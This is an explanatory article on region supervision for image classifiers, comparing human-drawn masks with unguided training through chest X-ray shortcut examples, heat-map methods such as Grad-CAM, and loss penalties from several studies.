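# Telling a neural network where to look, or letting it find its own cues

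## Cues, shortcuts and heat maps

Region supervision is a way of training an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category. People mark the parts of the training images they consider relevant, and the training pushes the model to base its predictions on those parts. Most classifiers instead go through unguided training, in which the model receives only images and labels and may use any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label. Most of the evidence on both methods comes from medical imaging, where a classifier that relies on the wrong pattern can cause a sick patient to be sent home, but one that finds a pattern no doctor has noticed could be very useful.

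### How a classifier learns, and why several rules can fit

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) explains that in the common 8-bit format, each number in a greyscale picture ranges from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour picture has three such grids. A classifier is a long formula that turns the grid into a score for each category, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple arithmetic, each working on the output of the layer before. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called parameters, and the chest X-ray network in the example below has 6,963,081 of them.

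During training, the network scores a batch of labelled images. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, and calculus shows which way to adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. The training program makes these adjustments and moves on to the next batch. After training, engineers try the model on a test set of images they held back. The loss depends only on the scores and labels, not on whether the network used the lungs or a tumour to produce the scores, so training treats two rules that give the same scores as equally good.

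*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used at least three cues: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More pictures of the same kind could not show which cue it used, because all three would give the correct answer. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, the network did no better than chance because it had learned to rely on position.

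Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) give a similar toy example in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their images were five pixels square, and either of two independent rules separated the classes. One rule used the four corner pixels, and the other used three pixels in the top row. The network learned the corner rule each time they restarted training.

Larger systems are less predictable. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They retrained the same systems, including some for medical imaging, and varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Models that scored equally well on held-out data performed differently on tests that were unlike that data.

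They distinguish this from a second situation, in which the misleading pattern carries information that the rest of the image lacks. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous. A model that ignores the ink will score worse on held-out pictures from the same clinic, however well it is trained. Steering a model away from the ink will therefore lower its held-out accuracy, whereas steering it toward a better rule need not do so when several rules predict equally well.

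### One chest X-ray

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. One of these X-rays might show a cloudy patch in the lungs, which is what a radiologist would look for. It might also show, in a corner, a small metal token that the technician placed to mark left or right, and whose appearance varies from hospital to hospital. A third cue, invented for this example, is a faint change that pneumonia leaves in the tissue outside the lungs, which no textbook lists.

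All three are cues, patterns in the input that help predict the label. The token is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably when the network is in use. It has nothing to do with the disease, but pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so knowing the hospital helps a lot in predicting pneumonia.

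AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three films with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2. The film with pneumonia scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.0.

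The films can be ranked by hospital alone, without looking at the images, by placing every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film. About 91% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the films without pneumonia came from the NIH. If one film with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 73% of the time, and the ranking is right. In another 25% of pairs, both films come from the same hospital and tie. Counting each tie as half right gives 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test films.

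Their network, trained on data from both hospitals, reached 0.931 on new films from the same two places and 0.815 on films from Indiana University. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. On films from Mount Sinai alone, where identifying the hospital cannot help, the same network scored 0.805, and on films from the NIH alone it scored 0.733. So it may not have become worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana, where it could no longer raise its score by telling the two original hospitals apart.

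A second experiment suggests that the shortcut can also reduce accuracy at other hospitals. The researchers built training sets of equal size that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on films from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because they rest on only 39 films with pneumonia.

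The faint change outside the lungs is an unexpected cue, meaning one that experts did not name or mark in advance. The term has to leave open whether the cue is real or a shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it did so correctly on more than 99.9% of the films from the two large sites, without needing the token. When they divided 100 of the NIH films into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the cause is small differences in how each site takes, processes and compresses its images. A faint pattern in the tissue could therefore come from the disease or the scanner, and nobody could tell which by eye. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds that traces of a patient's age, sex or race can also act as unintended predictors of a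 diagnosis.

A mask is a map that marks each pixel 1 if people consider it relevant and 0 if they don't. (Ross and colleagues instead use 1 for irrelevant pixels.) For a chest film, the obvious mask is the outline of the lungs. Drawing thousands of outlines by hand is slow, so Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, took theirs from a public collection in which another neural network had traced the lungs. After an automatic quality check, they had 93,203 films with usable masks. They used each mask in two forms, the exact outline and a rectangular box around it.

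### Three ways to make a heat map

A mask marks the parts of an image that people think matter. To compare these with the parts a model uses, researchers compute a heat map (also called a saliency map or attribution map), which shows how strongly each part of the image influenced a prediction. Some forms of region supervision penalise the model during training when its heat map differs from the mask.

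The oldest of the three common methods uses input gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, hold the trained network fixed and compute, for each pixel, how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The brightness of the map at row i and column j is |∂S/∂x_ij|, where S is the score for pneumonia and x_ij is the pixel's value. For colour images, they take the largest value across the three channels. If one extra grey level on a pixel of the metal token moves the score by 0.03, and the same change on a lung pixel moves it by 0.001, the token will be thirty times as bright on the map. The method takes little computation because a single backward pass through the network covers every pixel. But it measures sensitivity to tiny changes, and Ross and colleagues point out that these gradients can be uninformatively small when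 an image lies far from the boundary between two classes.

Grad-CAM works on regions instead of pixels. It suits convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where the filter's pattern turned up. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and proceed as follows:

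1. For each feature map A_k, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell, and average over the grid. The result is a weight α_k.
2. Multiply each map by its weight and add them up, cell by cell.
3. Set every negative total to zero.

For example, one map might respond to cloudy texture and have a weight of 2, while another responds to metal edges and has a weight of 3. A lung cell with values 4 and 0 then scores 8, and the corner cell, with values 0 and 5, scores 15 and appears brighter. The third step removes anything that counted against pneumonia, so the picture shows only evidence for it. The picture is also blurry because the grid is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. For several newer designs, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability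 Transfer?*, had only a 7 by 7 grid.

The third method is to cover part of the image and record how the network's output changes. It needs no calculus, and it is the most direct of the three because it tests the effect of changing the image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. With a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network then classified the picture as "tennis ball". The method is slow because the network must run once for each position of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave very similar maps with orders of magnitude less computation.

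### Attention weights are something else

Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, have attention weights that people often plot and take for a heat map. A typical vision transformer cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches and adds one extra unit, the class token, which collects information for the final decision. In every layer, several attention heads compute weights that set how much each unit takes from the others. Within each head, the weights for each unit add up to one. A plot of the class token's weights over the image shows some patches brighter than others.

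The three methods above all track the score of a particular class. Attention weights are an intermediate step in the arithmetic and do not involve that score. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) write in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that attention indicates how patches exchange information, but does not by itself show which of them matter to the decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds the mathematical objection that quite different attention patterns can produce near-identical predictions.

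A chest X-ray study shows how wide the gap can be between where a network attends and what changes its prediction. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 heads of one transformer and found one that put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch, a scrap of text in the corner of a film. An even spread would give each patch about 0.5%. The same head favoured the corner over the lungs in 62% of 200 films. They then switched off that head in a version of the network trained on chest X-rays. The predicted label changed in 10 of the 200 films, and no more often in the films where the head had favoured the corner (4.9%) than in the rest (5.2%). Switching off two more heads as well changed 20 labels, again with no clear difference between the groups.

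Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that information about the text also travels through other heads. Their experiment does not distinguish this from the possibility that the text hardly matters to these predictions, which fits the numbers equally well. They also found that covering part of an image can draw attention to it. When they hid the text under flat grey, attention to the corner rose because the grey patch stood out. They had to fill the gap with realistic texture to get a clean result.

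### Measuring agreement with a mask

The usual measure of agreement between a heat map and a mask is the overlap score, or IoU (intersection over union). It is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. A heat map has no edge, so researchers first choose a brightness cut-off and keep only the part above it. For example, if a film is divided into 100 equal squares, the lung mask might cover 40 and the bright part of the heat map 20, with 15 squares belonging to both. Together they cover 40 + 20 − 15 = 45 squares, so the overlap score is 15/45, or about 0.33.

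That score looks poor for a map with three quarters of its bright area inside the lungs. If the model relied only on a four-square patch of real pneumonia, entirely inside the lungs, the score would be even lower, at 4/40, or 0.1. A score can therefore be low because the mask is large, and even a high score shows only that the map agrees with people. Eshghi and colleagues treat this agreement as separate from faithfulness, which is whether the highlighted evidence affects the model's output.

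### What a mask removes

If the mask is drawn around the lungs and training succeeds completely, the model depends on nothing outside the mask. It then uses neither the metal token nor the faint change in the tissue, because the mask marks only locations and doesn't indicate which patterns in them are real.

Masking out everything but the lungs can remove known signs of disease. An enlarged heart is one of the five conditions that Sourget and colleagues studied, and an exact lung outline cuts the heart away, which is one reason they also tried boxes. Fluid around the lungs can fall outside the outline too. Doctors know about both signs and can redraw the mask to include them, but they can't do this for signs nobody has noticed.

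A lung mask leaves in place any shortcuts inside the lung outline. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that often lies across the lung on the film. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a classifier for collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on films that showed a drain and 0.770 on films that did not. A mask would do little to hide that tube. It removes both the shortcuts and the real cues outside the outline, while unguided training leaves both available to the model.

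## How training steers a model toward chosen regions

Researchers enforce a mask in many ways, from deleting the background to mildly rewarding a model for attending to the right place. In general, the softer the method, the more the model can still use cues outside the mask. In the chest X-ray example, suppose from here on that the faint change outside the lungs is a real sign of pneumonia, while the metal token is still a shortcut.

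### Removing the background

The strictest method is to delete everything outside the mask before training, by cropping the image or painting over the rest. The network never receives the token or the faint change, so it cannot learn to use either. If the mask is wrong, it can remove useful evidence in the same way. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes an automatic cropping step that sometimes cut off the wheels and lower body of cars, so the classifier lost any evidence in those parts.

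Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, scrambled the background instead. They kept the pixels inside the mask and shuffled the others, with a new shuffle each time the network received the image:

x_masked = x · M + shuffle(x) · (1 − M)

Here x is the image, M is the mask (1 for relevant pixels, 0 for the rest), and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Shuffling destroys shapes, including the token, but keeps the overall mix of light and dark and adds no regular artefact that the network could learn. A cue consisting only of the background's average brightness would remain after shuffling.

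A network that never sees a cue during training does not learn to ignore it. Viviano and colleagues trained networks on scrambled images and tested them on intact ones. In one artificial task, the networks had to count crosses, and a small box in a corner of the training images gave away the answer. Networks trained on scrambled images counted correctly, but their heat maps still highlighted the box.

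*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes two milder versions as comparisons. The first blanks out the background in a random share of the training images. The model can still learn a background cue, because the cue remains useful in the images left intact. The second pastes the object onto a background from a different photograph. Background cues stay visible but no longer reliably go with the label, which discourages the model from using them.

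### Penalising the gradient outside the mask

Ross and colleagues leave the image intact and add a penalty to the loss. Their full loss has three parts:

L = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log(ŷ_nk) + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log(ŷ_nk))² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here n indexes images, k indexes classes and d indexes pixels. The first part is the ordinary classification loss, called cross-entropy, where y_nk is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives that class. In the second part, x_nd is the value of pixel d in image n, and A_nd is 1 if people consider that pixel irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how fast the sum of the log probabilities over all classes changes as the pixel changes. The third part keeps the parameters θ_i small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third parts.

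A logistic model with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Let x₁ measure cloudiness in the lungs and x₂ the strength of some pattern outside them. The model converts x₁ + 2x₂ into a probability p of pneumonia, so the weights w are 1 inside the mask and 2 outside. Suppose p is 0.9 for one film.

1. The derivative of log p with respect to an input is (1 − p)w.
2. The derivative of log(1 − p), for the class "no pneumonia", is −pw.
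3. The two add up to (1 − 2p)w, which is −0.8w at p = 0.9.
4. For the outside input this gives −0.8 × 2 = −1.6, and the square is 2.56.
5. The inside input has A = 0 and adds nothing, so the penalty is 2.56 times λ₁.

The penalty depends only on the probability, the weight and the mark in the mask. It is therefore 2.56λ₁ whether the outside pattern is the metal token or a real sign of pneumonia. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the outside weight. At the same probability, a weight of 1 would lower it to 0.64λ₁.

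The classification loss counteracts this shrinking, because the outside pattern helps to predict the label. Under a moderate penalty, an outside cue therefore survives to the extent that it improves predictions on the training films. This favours the wrong cue in the example, because the token predicts the training labels strongly and the faint change predicts them only weakly. Ross and colleagues switched the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule in their five-by-five toy images by penalising the corners. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

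The formula also gives no penalty for a film on which the model is undecided between two classes, however large the outside weight, because (1 − 2p) is zero at p = 0.5. Ross and colleagues also tried using only the predicted class, but they kept the sum over classes because it gave slightly more stable results.

They shrank the irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging the relevant ones for two reasons. First, relevant gradients should be small when an image is far from the boundary between classes. For example, slightly more cloudiness on a film with obvious pneumonia should not change the prediction. Second, nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be for other images, whereas the target for an irrelevant pixel is zero. The drawback is that the penalty does not encourage the model to use the lungs. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature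 Attribution*, found that on photographs of skin lesions the 2017 penalty left a network insensitive to the relevant regions as well as the irrelevant ones.

Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over removal because masks may be imprecise even when people draw them. How much this protects a wrongly excluded cue depends on λ₁. Engineers normally pick such a setting by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on a validation set, a batch of images held back from training. If those images contain the same shortcut as the training images, this procedure will favour a weak penalty, because a model that uses the token scores best.

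They recommend raising λ₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about equal. In the worked example, the classification loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105, so a λ₁ of about 0.04 would balance the two. In most of their experiments, the gradients were far smaller and the right value was 1,000. Missing the balance by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ outweighed the classification loss so heavily that the network did no better than guessing. The rule uses only the sizes of the two terms, so it works the same way whether a mask is perfect or cuts off real signs of disease.

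### Two later gradient penalties

Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, apply the idea to medical scans, with outlines of tumours and other lesions as masks. Their first version penalises the gradient of the score for "unhealthy". The second, which they call contrast, penalises the gradient of the gap between two scores:

L = Σ L_c + ‖∂|ŷ₁ − ŷ₀|/∂x · (1 − M)‖₂

L_c is the classification loss, the sum runs over the training images, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₀ are the outputs for "unhealthy" and "healthy". The bars with the subscript 2 mean the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. A pixel that raises both outputs equally does not affect the decision, so the contrast version does not penalise it. If the outputs are raw scores, their difference in the two-input model is x₁ + 2x₂, so the outside gradient is 2 at every probability and the blind spot at 0.5 disappears. However, a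 lesion outline is a stricter boundary than a lung outline, because it excludes any real cues in the tissue around a tumour.

Ghitu and colleagues address a different weakness. A network can have a gradient of zero at the token's present brightness but respond strongly once the token is a little brighter. Their method penalises the largest gradient in a whole neighbourhood of the image:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max ‖A ⊙ ∇f(x + A ⊙ ξ)‖₂, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

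The first term is the classification loss for the model f on image x with label y. A marks the irrelevant pixels, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and ∇f contains one gradient per pixel. ξ is any change of total size below ε, and λ is the strength. Finding the true maximum is infeasible for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. They try random changes and keep the worst, search step by step for a bad one, or calculate an upper limit on the gradient.

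The third option comes closest to removing the background. If the calculated limit is small enough, no change of the permitted size outside the mask can noticeably alter the prediction. This is a useful guarantee that the model won't rely on the token, but it equally prevents the model from using the faint change.

### Comparing activations inside the network

A method from Viviano and colleagues, called ActDiff, works on the network's internal numbers. The network processes each training image twice, once intact and once with a scrambled background, and the loss penalises the difference:

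L = Σ [L_clf + λ_act ‖o_l(x_masked) − o_l(x)‖₂]

L_clf is the classification loss, λ_act is the strength, and o_l(x) is the list of numbers that layer l produces for image x. Viviano and colleagues used a layer near the end of the network, after the network has averaged its feature maps over the whole image.

Suppose one of those numbers is 5 for the intact film and 3 for the scrambled one, because the token adds 2. The penalty pushes the two values together, so the network learns to compute a summary that does not depend on the token. The faint change would create the same kind of difference, and the penalty would remove that too. Unlike with cropping, the network receives the outside cues during training and learns to ignore them. Viviano and colleagues also tried a version in which a second network learns to predict from the internal numbers whether the image was intact, while the classifier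 learns to make this impossible. This version was much harder to train.

Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, penalise the internal response itself:

L_TAP = Σ_l (1/N) ‖D(A, l) ⊙ F_l‖₁

F_l is the sum of the feature maps in layer l, N is the number of layers, and the bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. D widens the irrelevant region by a pixel in each direction and then shrinks the map to the grid of layer l. The penalty suppresses any response at the marked positions, whatever pattern caused it.

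The main attraction of Zhang and colleagues' method is speed. A gradient penalty requires the derivative of a derivative, which slowed training on one common network from 12.1 batches a second to 2.6, while their method ran at 11.8. They also found that under the 2017 penalty, responses to text tags on X-rays could reappear in deeper layers.

### Matching the whole heat map

The methods so far act on what lies outside the mask. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, also steer the model toward what lies inside. Their networks learn to tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones, and the loss compares the heat map with a map of the places people marked:

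L = (1/K) Σ_k [(1 − α) ‖s_k(human) − s_k(model)‖² − α log p(y_k)]

K is the number of images in a batch, p(y_k) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of image k, and α, which they set to 0.5, balances the two parts. The human map s_k(human) is brighter where more people marked the image. The model's map is a class activation map:

s_k(model) = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N

Each f is a feature map from the last convolutional layer, N is the number of these maps, and each w is the weight that the network's final layer gives to that map for the class. The result resembles Grad-CAM but takes its weights directly from the network, without gradients. Boyd and colleagues chose it because calculating gradients for every batch would have taken a lot of computation.

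Both maps run from 0 to 1. If people gave a cell 0.1 and the model's map gives it 0.8, the squared difference is 0.49. Swapping the two values gives the same result, so the loss penalizes neglecting a marked place as much as relying on an unmarked one. A cell at 0.1 where people marked nothing adds only 0.01, so the model can still use a weak cue outside the marked places as long as the marked places dominate its map.

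Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use a simpler two-sided penalty:

L = L_CE + (λ/B) Σ_b (H_out − H_in)

L_CE is the classification loss, B is the number of images b in a batch, and λ is the strength. H_in and H_out are the average brightness of the Grad-CAM map inside and outside the mask. Ross and colleagues left relevant gradients alone because nobody knows how large they should be. Using the Grad-CAM map avoids this problem because its brightness runs from 0 to 1. But H_in is highest when the map is bright across the entire mask, including parts that may hold no evidence.

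In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues compared four penalties that differ on this point. In the table, M is the mask, H is the positive part of a heat map, Ĥ is the map scaled so its largest value is 1, and sums run over all pixels.

| Penalty | Formula | Effect inside the mask | Effect on a cue outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | average of abs(M − Ĥ) | pushes toward even brightness | reduces it |
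| Per-pixel cross-entropy | −Σ M log Ĥ / Σ M | raises brightness everywhere | no direct penalty |
| Generalised 2017 penalty | Σ (1 − M) Ĥ² | none | reduces it |
| Energy | −Σ M H / Σ H | raises the total, in any pattern | reduces its share |

The second penalty is the most lenient toward both real cues outside the mask and shortcuts, because a heat map of equal brightness everywhere has a penalty of zero. Rao and colleagues propose the energy penalty, which falls as the share of brightness inside the mask rises, however that brightness is arranged. The model can therefore concentrate on the object even when the mask is a rectangular box that also contains background.

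### Penalising only the regions that matter most

Chen and colleagues object to suppressing all outside regions uniformly. Their method first works out which regions support a prediction. It divides the image into 50 regions and scores any set S of them:

F(S) = p(y | x_S) + 1 − p(y | x_rest)

The first term is the probability of the correct class y when the program keeps only the regions in S, and p(y | x_rest) is the probability when it keeps only the other regions. A set scores high if the model can predict the correct class from those regions alone but not from the rest. The search starts with the strongest region and adds one region at a time, up to ten. It stops early once the chosen regions alone give 80% confidence.

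Two penalties follow, each with a weight of 0.5:

- deviation = F({v₁}), if the top region v₁ lies mostly outside the mask, and 0 otherwise;
- redundancy = the sum of max(0, F(S_r) − F(S_{r−1})), over the lower-ranked regions that lie mostly outside the mask, where S_r is the set of the top r regions.

Suppose a lung region comes first with a score of 1.5, and adding the faint change raises the score to 1.7. There is no deviation penalty, and the redundancy penalty is 0.2. The penalty for an outside cue equals the useful evidence it adds, so a cue that adds nothing incurs none. Chen and colleagues describe the human mask as weak and possibly incomplete guidance, and they apply the penalties only at every tenth training step and only to images that the model classifies correctly with more than 75% confidence. But an outside region still receives the same penalty whether it is a real sign or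 a shortcut.

The results suggest the masks mattered more than the elaborate search. Across two collections of everyday photographs and three networks, average accuracy was 64.2% without guidance and 68.6% with the method. Blanking out backgrounds at random, using the same masks but no heat map, achieved more than three quarters of that gain, reaching 67.6%. The improvement also varied. One network rose from 41.2% to 55.9% on one collection, while another gained less than a percentage point on the other.

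### Steering attention

Training can also supervise a transformer's attention weights. These weights are a poor indicator of what decides a prediction, so supervising them gives only limited control over the cues the network uses.

*Hierarchy-Aware and Anatomy-Guided Learning for Lung Ultrasound Video Classification* (2026) describes a version for medical images. The mask marks the pleural line, a bright line at the surface of the lung, and becomes a target for the class token's attention:

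L = L_cls + λ_mask · (1/K) Σ_h L_h

L_cls is the classification loss, L_h is the mismatch between the target and the attention of head h, K is the number of supervised heads, and λ_mask is the strength of the supervision. The experiments supervised three or six heads in the eighth or twelfth block of the network and left the other heads unsupervised. By those blocks, the patches have exchanged information, so a patch on the pleural line may carry traces of a cue elsewhere in the image. The class token could therefore take in that cue, real or not, while attending only to the line.

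Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer, allow similar training. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, use this loss:

L = L_NTP + λ · (1/N) Σ_l Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i,l)

L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next piece of text, and λ is the strength of the penalty, which they set to 1. N is the number of layers, l is the index of a layer, P_i is the share of attention that image patch i should receive, and Q_i,l is the share it receives in layer l from the last piece of the answer. If the target gives half to each of two patches, and the model gives them a quarter each and the other half to a corner, the penalty for that layer is log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty falls to zero as the corner's share moves evenly to the two patches.

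Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. An answer earns one point for being correct, one for following the required format, and up to one for this ratio:

saliency reward = (saliency inside a human-drawn box) / (saliency in the whole image)

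Saliency here means how much each patch contributed directly to the words the model wrote. A correct, well-formatted answer that draws only on evidence outside the box earns 2 points, the same as a wrong one that draws only on evidence inside it. A correct answer based on a real cue outside the box therefore never scores lower than a wrong one, but it does score lower than a correct answer based on evidence inside the box.

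All these methods fix the target region in advance. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, take it from the model's own reasoning. While the model reasons in writing, a second model draws boxes around the objects that each step mentions, and the step earns a score:

φ(s) = (average saliency inside the boxes for step s) / (highest saliency anywhere in the image)

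Saliency here is the attention from two selected heads, and its score has a weight of 0.4 in the reward, against 1 for each of the other parts. This scheme excludes no region. If the model writes that the tissue beside the lungs looks unusual and the second model can locate that tissue, the first model is rewarded for attending to it. The model gets no reward for using a cue that it doesn't mention.

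Over 25 tests of visual reasoning, the model trained with the attention reward averaged 64.3, compared with 63.5 for the same training without the reward and 63.6 for Gong and colleagues' method. The training mainly taught the model to write about places it already attended to. Its reasoning shortened from an average length of 230 to 150 and referred to larger regions. When Berger and colleagues gave the model identical text before and after training, the two rewarded heads put 46.2% of their attention inside the boxes both times. Across all heads in that layer, the share rose only from 61.2% to 62.1%.

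### Who draws the masks

Each method depends on a person or program to decide what is relevant. Medical specialists are the most obvious source of masks, but their time is expensive, so researchers look for ways to use fewer or rougher ones. Ross and colleagues needed masks on about 1,000 of their toy images, or 5%, to switch the network's rule, but only 50 when every training batch included some of the masked images. Rao and colleagues replaced exact outlines with boxes and needed them for as few as 1% of the images. Ghitu and colleagues found that the quality of the masks mattered more than their number.

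Boyd and colleagues hired 363 online workers to view pairs of faces, one real and one generated, and to highlight the regions that supported their choice. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, and the researchers kept only the markings that came with correct answers. This filter also keeps markings from lucky guesses, which may not show anything useful. A guess is right half the time, so if each worker either knew the answer or guessed blindly, about 45% of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

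Eye tracking could yield masks from radiologists' ordinary work, but a radiologist looks all over a film and often reports several findings. In *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, Lee, Go and colleagues (2026) tested how well gaze locates 987 findings that radiologists had also marked by hand. The brightest point of the full gaze map fell inside the marked area for 40.6% of them. A map of where each kind of finding usually occurs, which used no gaze data, did better at 50.4%. Using only the gaze from shortly before the radiologist mentioned the finding until the end of the sentence raised the figure to 62.1%, and combining timing, usual location and words such as "left" raised it to 78.9%.

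A small model that learned how much weight to give each glance reached 82.5%, but experts still had to draw some marks by hand to train it. It also moved the map toward findings that the radiologist named, so it would tend to discard an odd patch of tissue that the radiologist had looked at for a long time but left out of the report.

Segmentation models, which trace the outline of an object, take even less effort. Hundal and colleagues point to SAM 3, a model from Meta that outlines whatever a user's prompt specifies. *Learning to Look* (2025) describes maps that need no human marking, made by a vision-language model that responds to phrases such as "a photo of a digit". Hundal and colleagues consider such language-derived maps too rough. On photographs of pets, networks trained with exact outlines had overlap scores of 0.67 to 0.80, against 0.03 to 0.05 for networks trained with the rougher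 maps. However, the comparison favours the exact outlines because the test also used them as its standard.

People can only write prompts for cues they have noticed. Zhang and colleagues avoid having to name the cue by training a teacher model on a small set of clean images, without the shortcut, and marking as irrelevant every pixel to which the teacher is insensitive. If the teacher had learned to detect the faint change in the tissue, its masks would leave that change available to the final model. But their teacher trained on as little as 1% of the data, which is very little for learning a faint cue.

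## The case for steering

Supporters of region supervision point out that labelled images are often not enough to distinguish a disease from whatever happened to accompany it. Ross and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may fail elsewhere "no matter how well it is tuned". The missing information has to come from outside the dataset, and people who know the disease are the obvious source.

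### The asthma rule

A well-known example comes from patient records rather than images. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. Another program learned a readable rule that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

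The rule that asthmatic patients were less likely to die of pneumonia matched the records. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers took it to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A program that used the rule to decide who could go home would have denied them that treatment. Testing the program on held-out records would not have revealed the mistake, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received intensive care too.

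The researchers knew several ways to repair the networks, such as removing asthma from the data. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because nobody could inspect them for similar mistakes, such as a rule that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression, where they could simply change the weight on asthma. Ross and colleagues cite the case to support their penalty, although they describe the outcome as hospital readmission when it was death.

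The case shows why a model may need knowledge that its training data lack. It supports masks less strongly, because the doctors corrected a rule they could read, whereas a mask only rules out places in an image. Caruana (2022) adds that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under the usual care. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on how the model is used as well as on the data.

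### What an X-ray reveals about the hospital

Misleading information can be much harder to notice in images. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital that almost any chest X-ray came from. They also found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation in the network's representations of the images than pneumonia did.

Training on a single hospital's films does not solve the problem. Another network separated 5,805 of Mount Sinai's inpatient films from 449 emergency films without error. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with light and dark reversed. The researchers discovered this only by looking through the images by hand.

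Zech and colleagues complain that standard networks ignore basic medical knowledge, such as the fact that pneumonia is in the lungs. A lung mask supplies this fact, but their results suggest that a mask would not be enough. The network could identify the hospital from any one of about 36 of a film's 49 regions, leaving only about 13 from which it could not. If the lungs cover 40% of the film, or about 20 regions, the network could still identify the hospital from at least seven regions inside them. Some of the evidence in those regions' scores may come from outside the lungs, because each score also depends on the surrounding pixels.

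### Two early demonstrations

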